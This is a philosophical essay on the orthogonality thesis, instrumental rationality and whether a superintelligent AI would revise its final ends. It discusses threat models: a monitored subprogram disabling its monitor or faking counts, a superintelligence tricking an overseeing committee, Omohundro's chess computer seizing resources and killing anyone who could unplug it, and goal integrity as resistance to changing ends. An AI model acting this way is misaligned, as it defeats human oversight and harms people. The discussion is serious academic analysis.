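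Yudkowsky illustrates the point by imagining aliens who pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and we would remember to grow and eat food along the way. Yudkowsky infers that an agent could plan just as well if it wanted paperclips for their own sake.

The people in these examples want paperclips only as a means, so there is still a gap in the argument. A critic could say that wanting paperclips for their own sake would handicap an agent in a way that being paid for them does not. Yudkowsky describes a possible handicap, which is that the agent might need a blind spot to stop it noticing that its end was pointless, and the blind spot would make it worse at thinking in general. Nobody has shown that such a blind spot would be necessary. This seems to be the strongest argument for the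 thesis, because it makes clear what critics would need to find.

Armstrong next considers machines about as capable as people. If engineers build one with a separate utility function, they can swap that function for another. He admits that this doesn't help with neural networks or other designs that lack one, so he turns to human beings. People have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and "instinctive accountants". If we could copy a human mind into a computer, we could build a machine with any end that a person has had. This is good evidence about those ends, but all these people had many other desires too. Nobody has ever cared only about paperclips, and Armstrong concedes that altering a copied mind to give it such an end is more speculative.

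Armstrong also suggests turning instrumental ends into final ones. A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, and is no less intelligent for it. Armstrong imagines putting the gunman and the victim into one program, in which a simple monitor counts paperclips and deletes or punishes the rest of the program if the count is too low. But the threatened part has survival as its goal, and might do better by disabling the monitor or faking the count. It would get better at this as it became more capable. The proposal might work for the human-level machines Armstrong has in mind here, but it gives little support to the thesis at higher levels of capability.

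His "anti-agent", whose only end is to frustrate some other agent's plans, avoids this problem. A vengeful person might have such an end even after an enemy's death. Someone who knows how to help a person generally also knows a good deal about how to hinder them. So if a capable agent can have a certain end, it is hard to see why another couldn't have the opposite one.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for machines more capable than any person. The process that produces them might fail to reach some ends, or might lead all of them to the same few. He calls the second possibility convergence and argues that it is very unlikely. Designers with unusual ends would do everything they could to stop their machines from drifting towards different ones. And if designers can't give their machines the ends they intend, we need some reason to think that their failures will all lead to the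 same ends.

Armstrong quotes an online commentator's joke about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But a chess program only has to represent chess, while people who expect intelligent agents to converge on similar goals have in mind agents that understand hunger.

Armstrong's argument about oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if a government adopted some policy. Armstrong imagines attaching one to a human-level agent that wants paperclips. The agent asks the oracle what each plan would lead to and chooses the best, so the combined system is superintelligent and pursues paperclips.

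The agent wouldn't have to think of the best plan itself, because it could ask the oracle which plan would produce the most paperclips, and that too is a question of fact. A critic would then have to argue that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would refuse to answer or lie. This might be true if any system able to search through so many plans had to have ends of its own, but that is a large claim about prediction, and the critic would have to defend it separately.

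Armstrong's other proposals for superhuman machines are weaker. He suggests having a committee of human-level AIs check everything the superintelligence does, but concedes that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any such committee.

### Different claims under the same name

Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments don't prove the orthogonality thesis for agents that people could build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also points out that he argues mostly against the claim that all superintelligences would share a small set of ends. Even if that claim is false, their ends could still be strongly correlated, as human ends are. Whether this is a problem for the thesis depends on which claim we mean by it.

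Bostrom's claim is about logical possibility. He says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen end would be easy in practice. His narrow definition of intelligence makes the claim of logical possibility nearly trivial. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. If intelligence is just skill at getting outcomes that rank highly, its definition already allows any ranking.

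The thesis isn't completely trivial, however. We define an equilateral triangle by its sides alone, yet its angles are always equal. Similarly, an agent good enough at prediction and planning might turn out to have certain ends, even though the definition of intelligence doesn't mention them. Armstrong notes that people who deny moral facts may find the thesis too obvious to defend. He defends it because others reject it. For example, András Kornai's work on AI morality starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's freedom and well-being.

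Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak form, for any tractable end, there is a possible agent that pursues it. On the strong form, such an agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, and is as easy to design as its end is to pursue. Some ends may still be impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be true in practice, not by definition. He would count it against the thesis if an agent that reflected on itself found it especially hard to keep pursuing paperclips. His strong form is therefore a substantive claim even on a narrow definition of intelligence.

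In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use "weak" and "strong" differently. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any level of intelligence and any final end, the two are compatible in some environment. Their strong thesis is that the two are compatible in every environment. They accept the weak thesis but challenge the strong one with counterexamples in which a machine rewrites its final ends so that other powerful agents will trust it.

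How much the machine changes its own ends depends on how powerful it is relative to other agents. If it is far more powerful than everyone else, Miller and colleagues think the full orthogonality thesis applies. If it faces a few agents strong enough to matter, it will probably modify its ends somewhat. If it has to compete with many equals and barely survives, it will give up nearly all its original ends, and the survivors will have almost the same ends.

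The strong thesis is easy to refute because an environment can be hostile to almost any goal. If inspectors destroyed every machine they caught trying to make paperclips, few such machines would last, whatever the relation between intelligence and goals. The three environments are more useful for predicting what an agent will do. They also offer little reassurance to anyone who fears a single dominant machine, since nobody else could give that machine a reason to change.

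Some readers take the orthogonality thesis as the probabilistic claim that an agent's intelligence gives us no information about its ends. Bostrom's wording may encourage this reading. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a later restatement in which he calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables", though "with some caveats". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes a small poll in which 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small to show how common each reading is, and a comment on the second may have influenced the answers.

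Neither a narrow definition of intelligence nor arguments about what is possible support the claim about probability. Bostrom himself gives a reason to doubt it when he says that simple ends would be easier to build. The forum post suggests two more. Most developers want machines that are compatible with people, so most capable machines might be compatible too. Modelling social behaviour well might also be impossible, or much harder, without some genuine sense of social responsibility. Both suggestions are speculative, but either could be true without contradicting Bostrom.

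Finally, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". Tarsney says, more cautiously, that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final end, such as human welfare. He separates this from the claim that it is hard to give a system the ends we want, or to be confident that we have done so before we deploy it. The two claims differ because giving a system good ends might take deliberate work and still be easy.

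The claim about training doesn't follow from logical possibility. Someone could build a chapel from a pile of bricks, but tipping the bricks onto the road won't produce one. We need to know how training works to find out which ends it tends to produce.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an absolute separation of intelligence from values is highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A bat, for example, learns a great deal about the echoes of moths but nothing about their colour. Bostrom would agree that evolved creatures tend to have certain motives, and he makes this point about aliens. Values that develop alongside intelligence also need not be good.

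The criticism is stronger against the idea that a machine's ends don't affect how capable it becomes. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't need curiosity to do science well, since it would investigate whatever it expected to be useful for making paperclips. That may be true of a machine that already knows enough to judge which investigations will be useful. But a machine that is still learning can't always judge this, and it might learn more if it valued knowledge for its own sake. Training for capability might then tend to produce curious machines, though they wouldn't necessarily be kind.

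## Whether a rule about means can stand without a standard for ends

Instrumentalists hold that reason can assess means but not final ends, and Kant and Rescher think this leaves something out. Two other arguments are more threatening because, if they succeed, instrumentalists can't keep even their rule about means. Christine Korsgaard argues that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends they are required to have. John Broome argues that a requirement to have consistent preferences is empty until we say which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about.

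### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard thinks a principle is a requirement only if people can violate it. In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she distinguishes violating a principle of reason from making a factual mistake, such as taking petrol for gin. If people failed to take the means to their ends only because of such mistakes, the instrumental principle would just describe how beliefs about means affect people. "You really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would then be a prediction that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you.

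Korsgaard describes a woman who decides to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when it is time to ride. If her end is whatever she most wants at the time, she has done nothing wrong, since she most wants to get away and walking is a good means to that. We can say that she failed only if we think of her as still committed to the ride even though she most wants to leave.

We can set out the argument in five steps:

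1. People must be able to violate a requirement to take the means, even when they know all the relevant facts.
2. If a person's end were whatever she most wanted at the time, she would lose the end whenever she knowingly passed up the means, so she could never violate the requirement.
3. Having an end must therefore involve a commitment that can conflict with what she wants later.
4. She can commit herself to an end only if she takes it to be good in some way and thinks she has a reason to pursue it.
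5. So there can be a requirement to take the means only if there are principles that direct people to adopt certain ends.

Korsgaard concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the principle about means "cannot stand alone". She thinks its authority, like morality's, comes from the agent's autonomy, because willing an end is giving oneself a law.

The last two steps are the weakest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites R. Jay Wallace's objection that people can have ends in which they see nothing good. A man might intend to look through his ex-wife's holiday photographs on his laptop tonight while seeing nothing good in doing so. If he then sits in front of the laptop and never switches it on, he is as incoherent as someone who fails in the same way to carry out a sensible plan.

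Even if everyone must regard their ends as good, it doesn't follow that reason directs anyone to particular ends. Kant's poisoner may be sure that his victim deserves to die. Korsgaard needs a standard by which he could be wrong about this, and his commitment to the murder doesn't provide one.

Korsgaard also argues that someone who always let timidity, idleness or depression stop her from pursuing her ends would never really will anything. One desire after another would control her, and she would not exist as an agent. But this only gives her a reason to avoid failing constantly, not to avoid failing today. The argument also doesn't favour any particular end, since a man who has counted sand every afternoon for thirty years has a very steady will.

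### Humean replies

A simpler argument reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of the will. If the only truth about practical reason is that reasons pass from ends to means, then nobody has any reason to do anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because there are no reasons to pass on. Similarly, a law that heirs inherit the debts of the dead creates no debts in a country where nobody has ever borrowed.

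A Humean can agree with Korsgaard that the rule about means needs some support from a claim about ends, and can take that claim from the desire-based theory, which says that people's reasons come from what they most want for its own sake. On that theory, the madman has as much reason to start his nuclear war as the planner has to deliver her vaccines. The instrumentalist can therefore admit that she needs a premise about ends without admitting that reason favours good ends.

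Macleod, in *Instrumental Rationality and the Instrumental Doctrine*, argues that a means is rational only if the end it serves is rational. He thinks instrumentalists already have to accept this for ends that serve other ends. For example, if there is no point in repairing the freezer at a depot that is about to close, it isn't rational to look for a cheap engineer to do it. Macleod asks why final ends should be different, and whether we are prepared to call a sadistic dentist's methods rational because they are an efficient way to hurt his patients.

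The instrumentalist can explain why final ends differ from ends pursued for the sake of something else. Hunting for the engineer is pointless because the repair won't help the planner get anything else she wants. We can't criticise the dentist on this ground, since he wants his patients' pain for its own sake and his methods produce it. If we still refuse to call his methods rational, we need another word for what he has and a clumsy sadist lacks.

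James Dreier defends the Humean position with a puzzle adapted from Lewis Carroll, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Carroll's Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles offers him another premise, that if the first two claims are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that too and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles could keep adding premises forever without persuading him, because the Tortoise doesn't make inferences from the premises he has.

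Dreier imagines someone who has the same problem with ends. She intends to catch a train and knows she has to leave now, but stays in her chair. We might persuade her to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational, but then she would have two ends and take the means to neither. Dreier concludes that nobody can respond to reasons for action without already accepting the rule about means. He takes this to show that instrumental reasons are the only ultimate kind.

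The puzzle suggests that following the rule can't consist in having one more end. But it doesn't establish Dreier's conclusion about reasons. People need to be able to hear to follow spoken advice, but most spoken advice isn't about hearing. Similarly, there might be moral reasons even if an agent has to be able to connect means with ends before it can respond to them.

Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, defends Hume by giving up the norm about means. He agrees with Korsgaard that people must be able to violate a norm, and adds that a norm of reason must be something we can reasonably expect of people. He argues that no version of the norm about means meets both conditions.

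Finlay starts with the rule that people ought to take the means to whatever they want. This asks too much, since a man who can give his wife a sapphire ring only by stealing one should give up the plan. The rule still fails if it lets people give up the desire instead, because someone who believes peace would require slaughtering half the world's population isn't irrational to keep valuing peace. Finlay ends up with a rule about intentions. A person should either intend the means she believes necessary or stop intending the end. He thinks this rule is beyond reasonable objection only because it is impossible to break.

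In Finlay's view, to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, which already includes intending whatever is necessary. It is less obvious that this includes intending the particular thing one believes to be necessary. Suppose Finlay turns on the light to avoid stepping on the kitten, knowing that this will also startle the fish. He intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish, even though he does both by the same action. He argues that means differ from side effects. As long as he believes that he can find the kitten only by turning on the light, his efforts to find it will be directed at getting the light on. So he can't intend to find the kitten without intending to turn on the light.

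Finlay therefore has to redescribe the usual examples. A smoker who has resolved to give up can have another cigarette and still give up tomorrow. If he has resolved never to smoke again, Finlay thinks he abandons that end when he lights up, however much he still wishes for it. Similarly, the woman who walks away from the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it.

This is plausible about the roller coaster. It is less plausible about Broome's hotel guest, who sings on the windowsill as the fire reaches him, because Finlay has to say either that the guest doesn't really intend to live or that he has lost track of what the window is for. Finlay also considers intentions that people keep while thinking about something else. A woman might intend to renew her passport and know she must post the form today, yet spend the whole day gardening. Finlay suggests that this could be a failure of memory,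 or that she didn't really intend to renew it at the time. But it seems natural to say that she intended to all day. Violations may be rarer than philosophers have assumed, but it's hard to believe they are impossible.

Korsgaard argues that if there is a norm about means, there must be other norms too. Finlay concludes that there is no norm about means, so he doesn't try to show that one could stand alone. He can still make sense of advice, because he thinks that "ought" recommends an action relative to some end. When I tell a baker that he ought to use lukewarm water if he wants his dough to rise, I am informing him about yeast, and I don't need to add that reason commands him to act on the information.

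### Taking the means or dropping the end

Philosophers call a rule like Finlay's final version a wide-scope requirement. Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Let *E* stand for his intending the end, *B* for his belief about the means, *M* for his intending the means, and *O* for "reason requires that". We can then read the rule about means in two ways:

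$$\text{narrow scope: } (E \wedge B) \rightarrow O(M)$$

$$\text{wide scope: } O\big((E \wedge B) \rightarrow M\big)$$

On the narrow reading, reason requires the politician to intend a murder because he is determined to gain power, which few people find acceptable. On the wide reading, reason requires only that he avoid a certain combination of attitudes, which he can do by giving up his ambition or revising his belief.

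The wide reading helps the instrumentalist against Korsgaard. The politician is incoherent if he intends to hold power and believes this requires murder but can't bring himself to intend the murder, whether or not he sees anything good in power. So the requirement applies to him without any premise about the worth of his end. But it doesn't direct him to take the means, because a man who gave up every project at the first difficulty would also satisfy it.

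The instrumentalist also has to explain why people ought to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers. Jonathan Way points to the attention and effort that people waste when they intend an end without intending the means. A Humean can accept this, as long as those people could have put the effort into something else they want. Michael Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, and that we have an intrinsic reason to govern ourselves. This is harder for an instrumentalist to accept, because if that reason holds whatever people want, then reason gives them self-government as an end.

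Joseph Raz doubts that instrumental rationality is a distinct norm. He thinks a reason to achieve an end is also a reason to follow a plan that would help achieve it. On this view, a woman's reason for ringing the dentist is her reason for getting rid of her toothache, and there is no further requirement to take the means. If she intends to have the tooth out but doesn't intend to ring, her rational capacities aren't working properly, much as double vision shows that something is wrong with a person's eyes.

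Raz accepts that working rational capacities are valuable, but he denies that it is valuable for them to work on every occasion. Suppose a man can't rid himself of the intention to kill his boss. He would become more coherent by also intending to buy the poison, but that would hardly be an improvement.

One objection to Raz is that incoherence seems to call for a response. When people notice that they intend an end but aren't doing anything about it, they feel pressure to change something. Raz could borrow an explanation from Niko Kolodny, who thinks people in this position usually already believe they have reason to make some particular change. A friend who points out the incoherence reminds them of that belief. The belief may be false, as it would be if the man thought he had good reason to buy the poison.

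If Raz is right, reasons for means depend on reasons for ends. Korsgaard says much the same, but Raz doesn't need her account of willing to show it. An instrumentalist could still accept Raz's view and hold that desires supply the reasons for ends.

### Maurice's holidays

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome considers the moderate Humean view that people may prefer anything as long as their preferences are coherent. Coherence requires transitivity, which the shopper with her three apples violated.

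Broome describes a man called Maurice whose preferences seem circular. Between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice prefers to stay at home, because sightseeing bores him. Between visiting Rome and mountaineering, he prefers Rome, because mountains frighten him. But between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay.

Maurice can reply that we have described his options badly, because staying at home involves cowardice when he could have gone mountaineering but not when he could have gone to Rome. If we count these as separate outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. He likes staying at home when he could have gone to Rome best, followed by going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

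This seems a fair reply, but anyone with circular preferences could say something similar. Write *x*|*y* for "getting *x* when *y* was the alternative", and use *H*, *R* and *M* for home, Rome and mountaineering. Maurice's three preferences are then

$$H|R \succ R|H, \qquad R|M \succ M|R, \qquad M|H \succ H|M$$

The shopper could insist that apple A when B was available isn't the same thing as apple A when C was available. If we describe all three apples this way, there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one comparison, so the preferences can't form a circle. We could do the same for any number of options and any pattern of choices between pairs. If we always allow this, nobody's choices between pairs can violate transitivity.

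Broome concludes that we must count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the presence of another apple on the shelf probably isn't. But then reason requires people to be indifferent between certain outcomes, and a Humean was supposed to deny that reason requires anything of this kind.

A Humean can instead separate outcomes whenever the person cares about the difference. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends this moderate Humean position, arguing that standard decision theory assumes a description of the problem that captures everything relevant to the agent. On this view, if Maurice cares about cowardice, we left something out when we wrote "home" twice.

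It is hard to find out what Maurice cares about without relying on his word. He can never choose between staying at home when he could have climbed and staying at home when he couldn't, because climbing is either available to him or not. If we infer his preference between the two by assuming that he is consistent, we can't then use that preference to test whether he is.

But other choices can provide evidence. Suppose Maurice is at home with no plans, and a friend is about to invite him climbing. If he ranks the outcomes as he says, he would pay to stop the invitation, since he would feel obliged to accept it and would rather have an ordinary weekend at home. A man who simply preferred climbing to staying at home would welcome the invitation. So we can sometimes discover that a person doesn't care about the difference he mentions, in which case his preferences are circular.

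A defender of Maurice could describe the new outcomes more finely too, counting "home after paying to avoid an invitation" as a different outcome, and no single choice rules this out. But at some point it is better to stop adding distinctions that don't help us predict what Maurice will do next, and we can judge when to stop without deciding which differences it is rational to care about. So Broome seems right that transitivity doesn't constrain preferences until someone decides what counts as the same outcome, but he hasn't shown that only a rational standard for ends can decide this.

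*Rational choice*, a paper that shares its title with Elster's chapter, offers the Humean another test. It counts people's choices as rational if a sequence of decisions can lead them only to outcomes they would have been willing to choose directly from all those available. Suppose Maurice would choose only Rome if he were offered Rome, mountaineering and home together. If a travel agent first offers him Rome or mountaineering, and then offers to exchange Rome for home, he will end up at home and fail the test. The paper calls its constraints on choices over ends weak but not vacuous. They still depend on how we list the outcomes, because Maurice might say that staying at home after turning down mountaineering wasn't one of the three original options.

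Even if Broome is right, his argument supports only a modest standard for ends. It could count against Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, if the day of the week is no reason to prefer one pain to another. But the destruction of the world differs from a scratched finger in ways anyone may rationally care about. To give transitivity some content, we only have to count them as different outcomes, without saying which is better.

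### Being bound by a norm and performing well

Korsgaard and Broome ask what gives rational requirements their authority and content, not how well an agent achieves its ends. A chess engine, for example, might estimate how likely each possible move is to lead to a win and play the one with the highest estimate. If Korsgaard is right, no requirement to take the means binds the engine unless it has committed itself to winning. If Finlay is right, no such requirement binds anyone. The engine will beat most people in either case, so an instrumentalist persuaded by Korsgaard might have to change her philosophy without concluding that the engine is any less capable.

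In chess, which moves are likely to win depends on the rules and how the opponent plays. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory of conditional imperatives, similarly treats the question of which means would achieve something as theoretical, because it is about what is the case. Even Macleod allows that if we couldn't assess ends at all, reason could still establish whether a decision would bring about what the agent wants. So he can deny that the sadistic dentist's methods are rational without denying that they work.

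Raz's idea of proper functioning fits the engine better than the idea of a requirement does. If the engine calculates that a rook move wins and then moves a pawn because of a bug, it has malfunctioned. Its programmers have a reason to fix the bug because they want it to win, and we don't have to suppose that the engine has a reason of its own.

Designers can also decide some matters that instrumentalism leaves open. Korsgaard points out that the rule about means doesn't determine what to do when a person's desires conflict. Someone who gives up an affair for her overall happiness needs a view about what is good for her, such as that more satisfaction is better than less, to justify sacrificing one of her desires. This is a problem for people who think that instrumentalism supports prudence, but it needn't be one for the designer of a delivery system, who can enter how many minutes' delay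 is as bad as one broken vial. Even if she has no good argument for her number, the system can use it to make consistent choices.

The same is true of Broome's problem. Suppose a programmer writes software to book Maurice's holidays. If she lists "home" once and copies his preference between each pair of options, the software will keep changing the booking, and an airline could charge a fee for each change. She can prevent this by listing "home when he could have climbed" as a separate option, without judging whether Maurice is right to care about cowardice. She could even make the software distinguish holidays by whether the booking reference is odd, and it might become very good at getting him holidays with odd references.

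She does have to settle the list of outcomes before she tests the software. If she added a new outcome every time the software made a strange booking, she could describe every booking as a success and couldn't find faults. So Broome's worry about emptiness applies to performance as well, but she only needs a list that stays the same, even if it is arbitrary.

When nobody has written such a list, an observer has to work one out. Suppose a network learns to book holidays from thousands of people's past choices, and its bookings seem to go in a circle. The observer might conclude that it is incompetent when it is reliably avoiding something she hadn't thought to distinguish, such as staying at home after turning down a climb. She could test this by changing the offers one at a time, as we did with Maurice's invitation. Her experiments might show which differences affect the network's choices,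 but not whether those differences are worth caring about.

Doubts about the rule's authority could still affect the performance of an agent that thinks about norms. A woman who became convinced that nothing required her to take the means to her ends might lose heart and stop pursuing them. But she might also carry on as before, as most people do after reading Hume's skeptical arguments.

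## Whether a general intelligence would revise its final ends

An agent that can think about norms can presumably think about whether its own ends are worth having. A man who has spent years restoring a steam tractor may ask what the work is for, and sell the tractor. A machine that could think as well as he does could apparently ask the same question about making paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this possibility to attack a well-known argument that advanced AI might wipe out humanity.

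### The word "intelligence" in two premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any final end.
3. So a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who defend premise 1 mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for example, Bostrom uses the title word for an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every domain that interests us. People who defend premise 2 mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end, which is close to what we have called capability. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. The same mistake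 would let someone argue that a pale yellow suitcase full of books is easy to lift, because it is light and light suitcases are easy to lift.

General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but Müller and Cannon don't think this fixes the argument, because Premise 2 would then hold for only one part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might lead it to change its ends.

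They therefore try giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, they doubt premise 2. A person raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and choose another, so a machine that far outperformed people should be able to do so too. On their reading, the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence is unrelated to the ability to reflect on goals.

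This reading overstates the thesis. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that Bostrom separates intelligence from final goals but does not deny a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best available answers about what it ought to do, and even write excellent ethics papers, while caring only about paperclips.

### Stepping outside the game

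Müller and Cannon also try the instrumental meaning in both premises. Programs that play chess and Go already find better moves than any person, yet nobody fears them. Müller and Cannon's explanation is that such a program takes only the board into account. It has no information about what the pieces look like or that its computer has a plug. They use the term "frame" for whatever an agent treats as relevant to its problem.

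The AI theorist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that reasons about more than the game itself. It realises that it would play better with more processors and a secure supply of electricity. It might then study its opponents' weaknesses, or kill everyone who could unplug it.

Müller and Cannon think general intelligence includes the ability to move between frames. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame enough to think about its off switch would stop before thinking about its goals.

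They illustrate the question with an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who accept both premises seem to suppose that it could have certain thoughts but not others:

| Supposedly open to the system | Supposedly closed to it |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | It is more honourable to win by playing better. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
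| The more of the world I control, the better my chances. | Controlling the world might make others suffer and violate their rights. |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. |
| | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. |
| | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

The closed side includes four more thoughts: that stabbing the opponent would hurt her and is best avoided, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, that some goals are better than others, and that more overall utility is better than less.

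Müller and Cannon are right that it would be arbitrary to let the system think about bank robbery but not about promises. But their examples of wider frames don't show anyone changing a final end. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, and the adult presumably wanted a pleasant afternoon all along. Omohundro's computer finds out about its plug by asking what could stop it from winning. That question can lead it to any fact that affects its chances, including facts about what people think is wrong, but not to the question of whether winning is worth anything, because the answer wouldn't help it win.

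So a machine with only instrumental intelligence could apparently have as wide a frame as premise 1 requires. Müller and Cannon grant that such a machine could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that this would amount to a general superintelligence escaping human control.

### Four ways to keep an end

Müller and Cannon list four explanations of why a generally intelligent agent might go on pursuing a strange end:

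1. It cannot reflect on its ends.
2. It can reflect on them but does not.
3. It reflects on them but never revises them.
4. It revises them but does not act on the revision.

They find all four implausible because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. That shows that an intelligent being can revise its ends, but not that every one will. Reflection might also leave a goal unchanged, as it would if another man with a steam tractor asked himself what it was for and then bought a second one.

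Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies by going through the list. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its ends, since by definition it can do any thinking that people can do. He also agrees that it would act on any revision, because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve. If a machine said that it now valued ecosystems but kept making paperclips, we should conclude that its end had not changed. The pensioner with his number plates isn't a counterexample, since he has judged his end unreasonable but has not yet replaced it.

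Häggström is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final ends, though it would think about its instrumental ends constantly. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a cleverer being would do so even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation. He thinks the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

His main reply is that a superintelligence would rarely revise its final ends even if it did reflect on them. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead. To choose between the two ends, it needs a criterion. It has not changed its end yet, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips. It therefore keeps its end whenever

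$$E[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{keep the end}] > E[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{change it}]$$

A machine whose final end is to make paperclips would probably make few of them if it switched to caring about ecosystems, so it will usually decide not to switch. This reason for keeping final ends unchanged is known as goal integrity. It is an instrumental reason because the machine keeps its end only for the sake of the paperclips.

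The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are better than paperclips by some more fundamental measure, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final end. Its real end would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

Häggström later admits that this answer "has a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that an agent can have a stable final end, which is part of the theory he is defending. The problem seems serious, because his answer would let us deny that anyone ever revises a final end. If a woman lives for dancing until she is forty and for her garden afterwards, we could say her end was always to dance until forty and then garden. We could redescribe any change this way after it happened, much as the shopper with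 circular preferences could excuse them by redescribing her apples. So such a redescription isn't evidence that final ends are stable.

The paperclip calculation doesn't depend on this answer. It requires only an agent that makes every decision, including whether to change its end, by asking what would best serve the end it has now. An expected-utility maximiser with an unrestricted end would do this. People's ends often change in other ways. The dancer, for example, probably never decided to care about gardens. She started growing beans and found a few years later that she cared more about the beans.

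Häggström thinks people's flexibility may come from confusion about what they ultimately want, which a superintelligence would lack. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent to a paperclip maximiser is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Dung suggests that people's final goals might be their basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. But people also seem to value their children and friends for their own sake, and these ends do change. Dung also suggests, more cautiously, that intelligence and final ends might be independent in AI systems even if they aren't in people, because AI systems and people are so different.

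### When changing an end serves it

Goal integrity has exceptions, because an agent can sometimes best achieve its end by giving it up. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its own end. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser expects obeying to lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself. Häggström notes that some decision theorists would design agents to refuse such threats, so that nobody gains by making them.

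Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which a machine would rewrite its ends to win trust. The machine expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

The last condition matters if, for example, the machine promises to reward Alice for treating it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her. She foresees this, so she treats it badly. If the machine visibly changes its utility function so that it strongly prefers to keep its word, she can rely on the reward, and both of them do better. If she couldn't see the change, she would still have no reason to trust the promise.

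In one of their stranger cases, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself detest green paperclips and let everyone know. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to torment it, and the universe would contain more paperclips, which is what the maximiser originally wanted.

A series of changes that each seem sensible can also end badly by the agent's original standard. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, after which each values both objects equally. To add some numbers, suppose the paperclip maximiser expected to make 100 paperclips alone and expects 150 paperclips and 150 thumbtacks from the alliance, a gain of 50 paperclips by its original standard. Then a third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless both allies adopt its values. War would leave 40 of each object,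 while giving in would produce 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half weight on each object, giving in is worth 200 and war only 40, so the allies give in, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips.

The machine could have guarded against this by accepting the first change only if it also became unwilling to make any later change that was worse by its original standard. But its ally might then trust it less, since a machine that still judges changes by its original end might return to that end.

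*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* makes a more basic objection to goal integrity, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has, because the agent no longer has that goal. This fits the wide-scope requirement, which a person can meet by dropping an end.

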